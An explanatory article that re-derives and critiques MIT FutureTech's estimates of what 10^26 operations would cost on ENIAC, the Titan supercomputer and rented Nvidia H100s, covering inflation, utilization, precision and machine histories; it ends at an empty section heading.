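# How much cheaper computation became from ENIAC to the Titan supercomputer and the rented H100

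## The comparison and how a cost per operation is calculated

The cost of computation has fallen since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and one way to measure the fall is to price the same amount of arithmetic on machines from different years. Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson did this in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 post from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They chose 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), roughly the arithmetic needed to train a leading AI model. In 2026 dollars, they estimate that it would cost about $9 billion trillion on the ENIAC computer (1946), $12 billion on the Titan supercomputer (2012), and $105 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at 2026 prices.

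Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) for the United States Army. It calculated with vacuum tubes and was the first programmable, general-purpose electronic digital computer. Titan was a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that Cray built from ordinary processors and graphics chips. In November 2012 it ranked first in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The H100 is a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designed it for data centers, and AI developers often rent it by the hour.

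Claude Shannon, named in the title, founded information theory and showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the pieces before it. This is also the basic task of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. Brown and Fogelson asked whether a researcher of Shannon's day could have bought enough hardware to train such a model. No one could have in 1946, since the ENIAC price is about 70 million times the yearly output of today's world economy. A state or a very large company could have paid the Titan price. Both prices are extrapolated by multiplying the cost of one operation on the machine by 10^26, and they do not account for the algorithms or the training data.

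Dividing each published price by 10^26 gives the cost of one operation, and the reciprocal of that cost is the number of operations a dollar buys. The last two columns below come from these calculations.

| Machine | Price of 10^26 operations, from MIT FutureTech (2026 dollars) | Cost of one operation (dollars) | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^-5 | about 11,000 |
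| Titan, 2012 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^-16 | about 8 × 10^15 |
| Rented H100, 2026 | 1.05 × 10^8 | 1.05 × 10^-18 | about 10^18 |

The cost of an operation fell by a factor of more than 700 billion from ENIAC to Titan, and by a factor of a little over 100 from Titan to the H100. The post mistakenly gives the first figure as 719 trillion, which is a thousand times too high.

### Why 10^26

Developers seldom publish how much arithmetic a model took to train, so the figure of 10^26 operations for Claude Opus is an estimate. The research organization Epoch AI put one version, Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 and labeled the number speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch had no direct information about the training run, so it reasoned from smaller related models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than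 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest ones may have used more. Some other developers' models are well above 10^26. Our World in Data reported the same month that the highest estimate in Epoch's database was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25.

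The exact number of operations hardly matters for a comparison between machines. Each price is the cost of one operation times the same number, so if Claude Opus actually took half as much arithmetic, all three prices would halve and their ratios would stay the same. The comparison does depend on how the cost of a single operation is calculated and on what counts as an operation.

### Operations, speed and precision

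The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A floating-point number is stored as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. ENIAC did not store numbers this way, so for ENIAC "FLOP" means an ordinary addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) measures work, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed, like liters and liters per minute. Writers on computing use "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for both, and often only the context shows which they mean. A machine running at one teraFLOP/s, or 10^12 operations per second, would need 10^14 seconds, or about three million years, to perform 10^26 FLOP.

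The operation count also depends on conventions. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which could count as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how chip makers usually report speed, according to the notes on its data in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. For older models that used whole-number arithmetic, Epoch counts whole-number operations. It does not adjust for precision.

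Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that the machine uses for each number. A 64-bit number (FP64) has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number (FP16, or a variant called BF16) has about three. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over many steps, but AI models can mostly be trained with 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store, so a chip can process more of them per second. The H100 has a top speed of about 990 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Since the rent is the same, switching from 16 bits to 8 roughly halves the cost per FLOP on the same hardware, though each operation is less precise. This affects the comparison of the three published prices, because the Titan price is based on a 64-bit speed and the H100 price on a 16-bit speed.

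### Peak speed and utilization

Makers advertise peak speed, which is the most operations per second the hardware could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Nvidia's data sheet, for example, lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but that number assumes sparsity, a trick in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a set pattern. Training generally cannot use this trick, so the relevant peak for training is half as high. The data sheet does not make this clear, as Clark (2024) complained in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*

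No machine keeps up its peak speed on real work. Arithmetic units stand idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and whole machines stop for repairs. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a machine actually achieves. Clark assumed 40% for a well-run training job on H100s and mentioned that Google had claimed about 46% for its large model PaLM 540B. MIT FutureTech also used 40% for the H100 and 25% for Titan. It made no estimate for ENIAC, which amounts to assuming 100%.

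The cost per operation falls as utilization rises. If utilization goes from 40% to 50%, the same money buys 25% more operations, so each one costs 20% less.

### A machine that someone owns

With these quantities in hand, the calculation is a division. On top goes everything the owner spends on the machine over its life, and underneath goes everything the machine computes in that time:

**cost per FLOP = (purchase price + power × hours × electricity price) / (peak speed × utilization × seconds of life)**

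A hypothetical machine costs 800,000 dollars and draws 20 kilowatts. It runs for 50,000 hours, a little under six years, on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It uses 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost 100,000 dollars, so the owner spends 900,000 dollars in total.

Suppose the machine has a peak speed of 100 teraFLOP/s, or 10^14 FLOP/s, and runs at 50% utilization, so it delivers 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Over its life of 50,000 hours, or 1.8 × 10^8 seconds, it performs 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing 900,000 dollars by 9 × 10^21 FLOP gives 10^-16 dollars per FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would cost 10 billion dollars, which happens to be close to the published price for Titan.

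The simplified formula omits the building, the cooling plant, the staff and the interest on the purchase price, any of which would raise the result. It also assumes the machine draws full power throughout, even though half of its capacity is idle in the example. Because the denominator includes every second of the machine's life, the utilization figure must account for the nights and weekends when the machine is off as well as the losses while it is running. A figure measured during a single well-tuned job will be too high.

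### A machine that someone rents

A renter does not need to know what the chip cost or how long it will last. The formula shrinks to one hour's payment over one hour's work:

**cost per FLOP = hourly rent / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)**

Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s rents for $1.80 an hour and runs at 50% utilization. In one hour, which is 3,600 seconds, it performs 10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so each FLOP costs 10^-18 dollars. A job of 10^26 FLOP would take about 56 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip) and cost $100 million.

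Clark did the same calculation with real H100 figures in March 2024. With 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and a rent of two dollars per GPU-hour, 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million GPU-hours and cost 69.4 million dollars. Clark then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", which brought it to 104 million dollars.

That is almost exactly the 105 million dollars in the MIT FutureTech post, but only because the different assumptions behind the two figures happen to cancel out. Brown and Fogelson used 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed, and a rent of 1.50 dollars, which is three-quarters of Clark's. Together these changes raise the price by half. Clark's allowance for failures, which Brown and Fogelson leave out, also raises it by half.

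The formula for an owned machine counts only the purchase and the electricity, whereas rent normally also covers the building, the staff and some profit for the owner. This makes the H100 look somewhat expensive beside ENIAC and Titan. The bias is not guaranteed, because rents follow supply and demand, and in a glut an owner may accept less than the chip's full cost.

### Nominal and constant dollars

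A dollar bought more in 1946 than in 2026, so prices from the two years can't be compared directly. A price in the money of its own day is called a nominal price. Comparing prices across decades requires converting them into constant dollars, the money of a single chosen year, by multiplying each nominal price by the general rise in prices between its year and the chosen one. MIT FutureTech used a multiplier of 16.93 for ENIAC, so one dollar of the machine's day equals 16.93 dollars in 2026. Without this adjustment, the 9 billion trillion dollars would be about half a billion trillion. The H100's rent is already in 2026 dollars and needs no conversion.

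Strictly, each year's bill for ENIAC's electricity should have its own multiplier, because the bills came in over nine years. Using a single multiplier introduces only a small error. Even leaving out the conversion would change the ENIAC price by a factor of only 17, while the prices being compared differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Dollars per GFLOP/s

Many tables of historical computer prices use dollars per GFLOP/s, which is a machine's purchase price divided by its speed in billions of operations per second. This measure is easy to confuse with cost per FLOP, but the two are not interchangeable. Dollars per GFLOP/s is the price of computing capacity, and it leaves out the machine's lifetime, electricity and idle time. It is like a car's price divided by its top speed, while cost per FLOP is like the cost of driving a mile.

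The invented machine that cost 800,000 dollars has a peak speed of 100,000 GFLOP/s, so its price is 8 dollars per GFLOP/s. If it breaks down for good after 25,000 hours, half its expected life, that figure stays the same, but the cost per FLOP rises. The owner has spent 850,000 dollars, made up of the full purchase price and 50,000 dollars for electricity, half the amount expected over the machine's full life. The machine has performed only 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the cost per FLOP is about 1.9 × 10^-16 dollars instead of 1 × 10^-16.

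Converting a purchase price per FLOP/s into a cost per operation requires the chip's lifetime and utilization. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?*, an H100 delivers about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 4.5 cents per GFLOP/s, or 4.5 × 10^-11 dollars per FLOP/s. Assuming the chip runs for four years at 40% utilization, each FLOP/s of peak speed yields about 5 × 10^7 FLOP over the chip's life. Dividing the price per FLOP/s by this number gives about 9 × 10^-19 dollars per FLOP before electricity, close to the 1.05 × 10^-18 dollars calculated from the rental price.

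Comparing one machine's figure in dollars per GFLOP/s with another's in dollars per FLOP would, with these inputs, give a ratio wrong by a factor of about 5 × 10^16. An error that large is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice when someone correctly calculates a ratio in dollars per GFLOP/s and then quotes it as the fall in cost per FLOP. The purchase cost per FLOP is calculated over nine years at full speed for ENIAC and seven years at a quarter of full speed for Titan. This difference alone makes the ratio between the two machines about five times larger in dollars per GFLOP/s than in purchase cost per FLOP.

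## ENIAC: what it cost and how much it computed

The Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables. Each combination of gun and ammunition needed its own table, and by 1942 the Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland could not keep up. The physicist John Mauchly proposed an electronic machine that could, and the engineer J. Presper Eckert led its construction at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering.

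### The contract

The first contract, dated June 5, 1943, committed $61,700 for six months of research and development and a report. Nine supplements extended the work to 1946 and raised the total to $486,804.22, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). The supplements also required the school to deliver a working "pilot model" to Aberdeen instead of a report. The final total was more than three times the original estimate of $150,000 given in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Brief History of the ENIAC Computer*.

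MIT FutureTech rounded the total to $487,000, or about $8.2 million in 2026 dollars using its inflation multiplier. This paid for both the design and the hardware. A second ENIAC would presumably have cost less, but nobody built one, so the entire design cost is counted toward a single machine. The H100's design cost, by contrast, is shared among everyone who buys one.

The contract didn't cover most of what the Army spent on ENIAC after 1946. That spending included wages for operators and maintenance engineers, replacement tubes, and space for a machine that weighed over thirty tons and filled 1,800 square feet. The Army also kept adding equipment, including a motor-generator to steady the power supply and, in 1953, a small magnetic-core memory. Another addition, a 1,000-digit memory unit, arrived in 1949 after many delays and proved unusable (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014, *Engineering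 "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*).

### What ENIAC did in a second

ENIAC had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and a clock that ran at 100,000 pulses per second. Its main components were 20 accumulators, each of which stored one ten-digit decimal number and could add another number to it. An addition took 200 microseconds, a rate of 5,000 per second.

Multiplication took longer because ENIAC did it much as a person would on paper. One unit contained the multiplication table up to 9 times 9. It multiplied one number by each digit of the other, and each digit took as long as one addition. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers therefore took ten of these steps, plus a few more to combine the partial results. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps gives a total time of 2.6 milliseconds, or 13 addition times, which is 385 multiplications per second. Wikipedia gives 2.8 milliseconds, or 14 addition times, which is 357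 per second. Division worked by repeated subtraction and averaged 25 milliseconds, so ENIAC could do about 40 divisions per second.

ENIAC used fixed-point arithmetic, in which the programmer chooses a fixed position for the decimal point. A result too large for ENIAC's ten digits overflows, and one that is too small loses most of its digits. To avoid both, programmers had to work out in advance how to scale every quantity in the problem. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) lists this among the difficulties faced by a group of meteorologists who used the machine in 1950. A floating-point machine scales numbers automatically by adjusting their exponents. ENIAC would have needed several extra steps per operation to do the same, so counting each of its operations as a full FLOP is generous.

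The speeds quoted for ENIAC in FLOP/s are therefore conventions. The figure of 385 FLOP/s is the multiplication rate and ignores additions, which were 13 times faster. MIT FutureTech used 500 FLOP/s and gave no derivation. Three multiplications and one addition would produce that number, because the four operations take exactly 8 milliseconds. But scientific calculations usually have at least as many additions as multiplications, and an even mixture would give about 714 operations per second.

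Both figures are also for ENIAC doing one operation at a time. In its original form it could do several at once, so Hackaday's *ENIAC The Way We Were* (2017) calls the standard speeds somewhat misleading. An addition normally used two accumulators, one sending a number and one receiving it. If all 20 accumulators had worked in pairs, ENIAC could have done 50,000 additions per second. The Nuclear Museum's figure of "50,000 instructions per second" may come from this, although few real problems could have used all the accumulators this way.

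### Rebuilding the published estimate

MIT FutureTech assumed that ENIAC ran for nine years at 500 FLOP/s without ever stopping, and that it drew 150 kilowatts at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nine years is 78,840 hours. Putting these numbers into the formula for an owned machine gives:

**($487,000 + 150 × 78,840 × $0.02) / (500 × 78,840 × 3,600) = $723,520 / (1.42 × 10^11) = $5.1 × 10^-6 per operation**

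Multiplying by 16.93 converts this to $8.6 × 10^-5 per operation in 2026 dollars, a little less than a hundredth of a cent. At that rate, 10^26 operations cost about $9 billion trillion, which is the published price. Doing that many operations in nine years would take about 700 trillion ENIACs.

Electricity accounts for about $237,000, or a third of the total. Lynch puts the power draw at 140 kilowatts, the Ordnance Corps at 174, and Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, at "almost 200". Using 174 kilowatts would raise the cost per operation by only 5%, and using 200 would raise it by 11%. Doubling the price of electricity to 4 cents would raise that cost by a third. The assumption that ENIAC never stopped has a much larger effect.

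### How much of the time ENIAC worked

The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps credited ENIAC with 80,223 hours of operation between 1946 and 1955, slightly more than MIT FutureTech assumed, but this is probably just the time that passed while the Army owned the machine. It equals about nine years and two months without a break, nearly the whole time from the Army's acceptance of ENIAC in July 1946 to its final shutdown on October 2, 1955. ENIAC did not run continuously during those years. The Army took it apart in the winter of 1946–47 to move it from Philadelphia to Aberdeen and did not get it running again until the following summer. Haigh and colleagues found that it did little useful work for the rest of 1947.

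Tube failures are the best-known reason for ENIAC's lost time. A tube failed roughly every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC*, but the maintenance team eventually learned to fix a problem in 15 minutes. At that rate, tube failures alone would have stopped ENIAC about 1% of the time.

The rest of the maintenance took far longer. The room at Aberdeen had no special air conditioning, and the heat shortened the life of the tubes. The local power supply fluctuated enough to cause errors. According to the Ordnance Corps, the checking routine alone took about eight hours. The U.S. Army's *ENIAC* describes a shorter test procedure from March 1948, which still took between an hour and an hour and a half if nothing was wrong. Four people spent about half an hour of that time setting and resetting 3,600 switches.

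Changing from one problem to another was slower still, because ENIAC originally had no stored program. To set up a new calculation, the operators connected its units with cables and set switches on each one, in effect building a different special-purpose computer each time. This took days, and with checking it could take weeks.

ENIAC became more reliable after 1948. Weik put its trouble-free time at about 100 hours a week for its last six years, so even then it was available for about 60% of the 168 hours in a week. This roughly fits the schedule in *Description of the Eniac Converter Code* (Fritz, 1951), a manual for people preparing problems. ENIAC then ran around the clock from Monday to Friday and not on weekends, which allowed at most 120 hours a week.

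ENIAC could also be free of trouble without working on anyone's problem. By 1955 two faster machines at Aberdeen, EDVAC and ORDVAC, had taken over most of the work. In an average week between May and August of that year, ENIAC did 5.7 hours of chargeable work, according to figures from the Office of Naval Research. Engineers worked on it for 53 hours, and it stood idle for almost 99. The Digital Computer Newsletter (1956) reported that chargeable time fell to 2.7 hours a week in the autumn, while engineering still took 49. These were ENIAC's last months, so they are a poor guide to its busiest years, but MIT FutureTech's estimate counts these months as time at full speed.

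### The slower machine of 1948

In 1948 ENIAC became much quicker to set up, but it computed more slowly. The year before, the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested wiring it permanently to carry out a fixed list of numbered instructions. A programmer could then enter a program by turning switches on the function tables, panels originally meant for tables of constants, without rewiring the cables. The converted machine ran its first such program in April 1948 and worked this way until it was retired.

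ENIAC now carried out one instruction at a time and had to fetch and decode each one first. An addition took six times as long as before, and a multiplication took as long as 20 of the old additions, according to Haigh and colleagues. That is 833 additions or 250 multiplications per second. For equal numbers of each, the rate is 385 operations per second, which is coincidentally the original machine's multiplication rate.

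For a while the converted ENIAC was slower than that. Its first large job was a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for the Los Alamos laboratory, and breakdowns almost stopped the work. On April 28 the physicist Nicholas Metropolis lowered the clock speed from 100 to 60 kilohertz, and the machine suddenly became reliable. At that speed it could do 500 additions or 150 multiplications per second. Later changes made it faster again.

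A program also had to do much besides arithmetic. Of the 79 instructions in the first version of the code, 40 only moved numbers in or out of storage and another 20 shifted digits left or right. Because ENIAC could hold only 20 numbers electronically, the intermediate results of any large problem had to go through punched cards. Reading or punching a card took 0.6 seconds, long enough for 500 additions.

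The 1950 weather forecasts, the first made with an electronic computer, used only a small fraction of ENIAC's multiplying speed. Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann reported that each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, and that their four forecasts together needed about a million multiplications and divisions. History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoft & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast* quotes the passage. A million operations in 96 hours is 2.9 per second, just over 1% of ENIAC's maximum of 250 multiplications per second. Much of the time went on reading, printing, sorting and copying cards, of which the group produced about 100,000. They thought that with practice they could halve the time, which would have raised the rate to about six operations per second.

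Even this leaves out the preliminary experiments, and including them doubles the group's count of operations. According to Lynch, the group was at Aberdeen for 33 days and nights. Over the whole visit, ENIAC did about 0.7 multiplications and divisions per second.

### A low and a high cost per operation

In 1951 the Army charged outside users $35 per hour of time on ENIAC, or $800 for a full day, according to Fritz. MIT FutureTech's assumptions imply a cost of only $9.18 an hour ($723,520 divided by 78,840 hours). Inflation explains part of the gap, since American consumer prices rose by about a third between 1946 and 1951. Staff, tubes and repairs, which the published estimate leaves out, probably account for most of the rest.

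The table below combines these costs with different assumptions about how much ENIAC computed. The first three rows use the total of $723,520. The last row uses the Army's daily charge, which is in 1951 dollars and so has a smaller inflation multiplier of about 12.7. Every row except the MIT FutureTech one is a new calculation.

| Assumption | Cost per operation, dollars of the time | Cost per operation, 2026 dollars |
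|---|---|---|
| 5,000 additions per second for nine years, never idle | 5.1 × 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-6 |
| MIT FutureTech: 500 operations per second for nine years, never idle | 5.1 × 10^-6 | 9 × 10^-5 |
| 250 multiplications per second, 100 hours a week for nine years | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| Weather forecasts of 1950: a million multiplications and divisions in four days | 3.2 × 10^-3 | 4 × 10^-2 |

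So a low estimate is about a thousandth of a cent per operation, and a high one is about four cents. The low estimate is for a machine that only added, one number at a time, day and night. No one used ENIAC that way, although the Ordnance Corps wrote that it performed about 5,000 operations "for each second of its useful life".

The high estimate comes from a real job, but that job involved an unusual amount of card handling. The estimate also excludes additions, which Charney and his colleagues did not count. If there were as many additions as multiplications and divisions, the cost would be two cents.

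The third row is a more reasonable guide to ENIAC's whole life than either extreme. Its figure is about three times the published one and probably still too low, because it is calculated as if ENIAC multiplied continuously during every trouble-free hour and kept up the 100-hour week of its good years in the bad ones. However, the figure is based only on multiplications, and an even mixture with additions would lower it by about a third.

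### Compared with a person

Before ENIAC, the Army's tables came from people with desk calculators and from the differential analyzer, a mechanical device that solved equations with rotating shafts and wheels. Weik compared how long all three took to calculate the path of a shell that stays in the air for 60 seconds. A skilled person needed about 20 hours, the analyzer 15 minutes, and ENIAC 30 seconds. ENIAC was therefore 2,400 times as fast as the person and 30 times as fast as the analyzer. The Nuclear Museum gives 12 hours for the hand calculation, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast.

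The comparison also gives a rough check on ENIAC's speed. At 500 operations per second, ENIAC would do 15,000 operations in 30 seconds. To do as many in 20 hours, a person would have to finish one every 4.8 seconds, including writing down the result. That seems too fast, so either ENIAC averaged fewer than 500 operations per second on trajectories or the person used a method with fewer steps.

At the Army's 1951 rate, 30 seconds of ENIAC's time cost 29 cents. A person would have had to work for less than 1.5 cents an hour to match that. But this leaves out the set-up, which made a single trajectory expensive. If the set-up took two days at $800 a day, and a person with a desk calculator earned a dollar an hour, ENIAC would have become cheaper only after about 80 trajectories. The Army needed a great many, and the equations were the same each time, so ENIAC suited the work well.

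ENIAC's advantage was smaller on the weather forecasts. Lynch reports that von Neumann estimated one person would have needed five years to do the same calculations by hand. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 10,000 hours, compared with 96 for ENIAC. The machine was therefore about 100 times as fast as a person, or about 13 times as fast counting all 33 days the group spent at Aberdeen.

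## Titan: what it cost and how much it computed

Titan was an upgrade of Jaguar, a supercomputer that had ranked first in the world in 2009 using only ordinary processors. The laboratory wanted about ten times Jaguar's speed for roughly the same electricity, so it added GPUs, which do many more calculations per watt. Program director Buddy Bland recalled that people considered this risky. A review committee wanted proof that scientists could use the GPUs, and the team spent six months providing it, according to *Farewell Titan* (2019) from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), the part of the laboratory that ran the machine.

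Jaguar had 18,688 nodes, each in effect a separate computer, joined by a fast network. According to OLCF's *Titan Cray XK7*, the first phase of the upgrade ended in February 2012. That phase gave every node a 16-core AMD Opteron processor in place of two 6-core ones, along with more memory and a faster network connection. In the second phase, that autumn, each node received an Nvidia K20X GPU.

Slides by the laboratory's director of operations, *Measuring GPU Usage on Cray XK7 using NVIDIA's NVML and Cray's RUR* (Rogers, 2014), list peak speeds of 141 GFLOP/s for the Opteron and 1,311 GFLOP/s for the K20X. Across 18,688 nodes, that gives Titan a peak of 27 petaFLOP/s, with 90% from the GPUs. Titan took first place on the Linpack benchmark with 17.59 petaFLOP/s, or 65% of its peak (ORNL, 2012). All these speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic.

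### What the $97 million bought

The $97 million figure dates from October 2011, a year before Titan was complete. HPCwire's *GPUs Will Morph ORNL's Jaguar Into 20-Petaflop Titan* (2011) reported that Cray expected more than $60 million from the first phase and more than $97 million over the life of the contract. MIT FutureTech describes the $97 million as the cost of construction plus a one-time upgrade.

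When Cray won the contract, the laboratory planned to buy between 7,000 and 18,000 GPUs but had not decided how many, according to OLCF's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Awards Contract to Cray for ‘Titan’ Supercomputer* (2011). Bland told HPCwire that there was not yet enough money to put a GPU in every node, and Cray would receive considerably more than $97 million if the laboratory exercised its upgrade options. Every node eventually got a GPU. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration contributed less than $10 million in return for computing time.

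The final bill may therefore have been higher than $97 million, but nondisclosure agreements cover the exact amounts. If the original price included only 7,000 GPUs, the other 11,688 would have added about $12 million for every $1,000 each one cost.

The contract also excluded everything Titan inherited from Jaguar. Titan reused Jaguar's 200 cabinets and, initially, its disk storage, and Data Center Knowledge reported that Jaguar's cooling system could handle the new machine. OLCF (2014) wrote that upgrading in place "appreciably lowered the cost", and reusing the power and cooling systems alone saved about $20 million. Adding that $20 million back would raise the published cost per operation by 16%. *Inside the Titan Supercomputer* (Shimpi, 2012) reports that Cray gave the laboratory credit for old hardware it traded in, which may have lowered the price of the processors. If the $97 million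 is the price after that credit, it understates the value of the new parts.

In its budget plan for the facility, the Department of Energy counted the lease-to-own purchase of machines, their operation, and the staff and infrastructure needed to run them as a single investment. The Cray contract was one part of that investment, and staff were a separate expense within it.

Repair costs are harder to assign. From late 2015 to early 2017, many of Titan's GPUs failed because silver sulfide formed on a defective type of resistor until it broke the circuit. The only remedy was to replace the GPU. Wang, Oral and colleagues describe the failures in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* but do not say who paid for the replacements. In 2013, Cray paid to repair an earlier fault, cracked solder around the GPU connectors.

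### Rebuilding the published estimate

MIT FutureTech assumed that Titan ran for seven years, or 61,320 hours, at 25% of its peak speed. It put the power draw at 8,200 kilowatts and the price of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The formula for an owned machine then gives:

**($97,000,000 + 8,200 × 61,320 × $0.06) / (27 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 61,320 × 3,600) = $127 million / (1.5 × 10^24) = $8.5 × 10^-17 per operation**

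The published price of $12 billion for 10^26 operations implies an inflation multiplier of about 1.4 and a cost of $1.2 × 10^-16 per operation in 2026 dollars. That many operations would take 67 Titans seven years, or one Titan about 470 years.

### Electricity and years of service

Electricity accounts for $30 million of the $127 million. The 8,200-kilowatt figure matches Titan's draw during the Linpack run, which AnandTech's *Titan Takes #1 Spot on Top500 List with 17.59 Petaflops in LINPACK* (2012) gives as 8.21 megawatts. Titan typically drew less, around 7 megawatts according to Shimpi.

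However, the published estimate leaves out cooling and probably uses too low a price for power. Rogers added 23% to the computer's consumption for cooling and other overheads. One of the runs in the slides used 31,600 kilowatt-hours and cost $3,500, or about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price and with that overhead, seven years of electricity for a computer drawing 7,000 kilowatts would cost $58 million. This would raise the total by 22%, from $127 million to $155 million.

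Roughly seven years passed between Titan's installation and its shutdown, and scientists had full use of it for a little over six. Users first got access to the GPUs in March 2013, while the laboratory was still running acceptance tests, according to OLCF's *Titan Users Now Have Access to GPUs* (2013). Titan entered production that May and took its last jobs on June 30, 2019. The laboratory shut it down at the start of August to make room for a faster machine, Frontier.

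Titan had almost no value left by then. People asked why the laboratory could not donate sets of cabinets to research groups, but operations manager Stephen McNally told OLCF that even parts of the machine were not worth the cost of power and cooling. Cray took Titan apart for recycling, so it is reasonable to charge the whole purchase price to those years.

### How many hours Titan worked

Accounts of Titan use the word "utilization" in two senses. In *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer*, Bland told The Next Platform that utilization was close to 100% and that the laboratory reported 90% to the Department of Energy. Both figures refer to the share of available hours in which nodes were assigned to jobs, so a node counts as fully used even if its GPU does nothing.

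Titan was busy by that measure. In 2016 it was available 97% of the time and users took up 90% of the available hours, according to OLCF (2017), so nodes were assigned to jobs for about 87% of the year. The laboratory delivered 4.3 billion core-hours that year. Titan's 299,008 processor cores could have supplied only 2.6 billion, so the laboratory must have counted the GPUs as well. The numbers fit a rate of 30 core-hours for each hour on a node, with 16 for the processor's cores and 14 for the GPU's main computing blocks.

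Titan delivered a little over 26 billion core-hours in its lifetime. At 30 core-hours per node-hour, that is 870 million node-hours, or about 46,000 hours of the entire machine. This equals 5.3 years, or 76% of the seven years in the published estimate. To average 25% of peak speed over all seven years, Titan would have had to average 33% while it was running jobs.

### How much of the peak speed programs reached

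MIT FutureTech did not base its 25% figure on any measurement. According to its appendix, two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, called the figure historically reasonable.

Linpack's 65% of peak is close to the best a program could do. Linpack solves a large system of linear equations, which consists mostly of multiplying big blocks of numbers, so the chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Many scientific programs do only a few operations on each number and then wait for the next one. Before Titan was built, HPCwire noted that only a handful of programs had ever sustained more than one petaFLOP/s on any machine. One petaFLOP/s would have been less than 4% of Titan's peak.

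A bigger problem was that many programs did not use the GPUs at all. Scientists had to rewrite parts of their code to use them, and *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2014* (Barker, Bernholdt and colleagues, 2015) lists "Scientists Decline to Port to Heterogeneous Architecture" among the laboratory's major risks. Between May 2013 and April 2014, jobs that used only the ordinary processors took 54% of core-hours, according to Rogers. Jobs that could use GPUs took 33%, and the monitoring software could not classify the rest.

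A job that didn't use GPUs could reach at most 10% of a node's peak speed. So even if every other job had run at peak speed, Titan would have averaged at most about 52% of peak during the hours it was in use that year.

Even jobs that used the GPUs left them idle much of the time. In early 2014 the laboratory measured the share of each job's running time during which the GPU was active. The average was 53% for a program simulating the particles inside atomic nuclei, 49% for LAMMPS, which simulates materials and molecules, and 27% for NAMD, which simulates large biological molecules. These figures are upper limits on how much of the GPUs' capacity was used, because the software counted a GPU as active if any of its 14 blocks was running.

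Some programs did much better. Rogers compared two versions of WL-LSMS, a simulation of magnetic materials that consists mostly of matrix multiplication, on 18,561 nodes. The version without GPUs took 4 hours and 12 minutes. The version with them took 28 minutes, which was nine times faster and close to the tenfold increase in peak speed that the GPUs gave each node. Power draw averaged 6,160 kilowatts without the GPUs and 7,070 with them, so a job that didn't use them had only about a tenth of the machine's peak speed available but still drew most of the power.

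Bonsai, a simulation of the Milky Way, sustained 24.8 petaFLOP/s on Titan in 2014. It used mainly 32-bit numbers, and its speed was roughly a third of Titan's peak for 32-bit arithmetic.

GPU use seems to have grown over time, at least in large jobs. Wang and colleagues found that 59% of jobs on 10,000 or more nodes used GPUs in 2015, 42% in 2016, when the GPUs were failing, and 78% in 2017. Over the five years they studied, only a fifth of all jobs used GPUs. But 60% of jobs ran on a single node, and many of the small jobs were tests, so that share is a poor measure of how much of the machine's time went to jobs that used GPUs.

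These records allow a rough estimate of the average. If GPU jobs took half of the hours, their GPUs were active half of the time, and an active GPU ran at half its peak speed, the GPUs would have delivered 11% of Titan's peak, and the ordinary processors perhaps another 1%. The half-speed figure is a guess, and probably too high for programs that often wait for data. The 12% average is about half of what MIT FutureTech assumed, and counting the hours when Titan ran no jobs would lower it further.

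The 25% assumption is easier to defend for its intended use, training an AI model, because training is mostly matrix multiplication and anyone who rented 67 Titans to do it would write the program for GPUs. It is too high for the work that Titan actually did.

### A low and a high cost per operation

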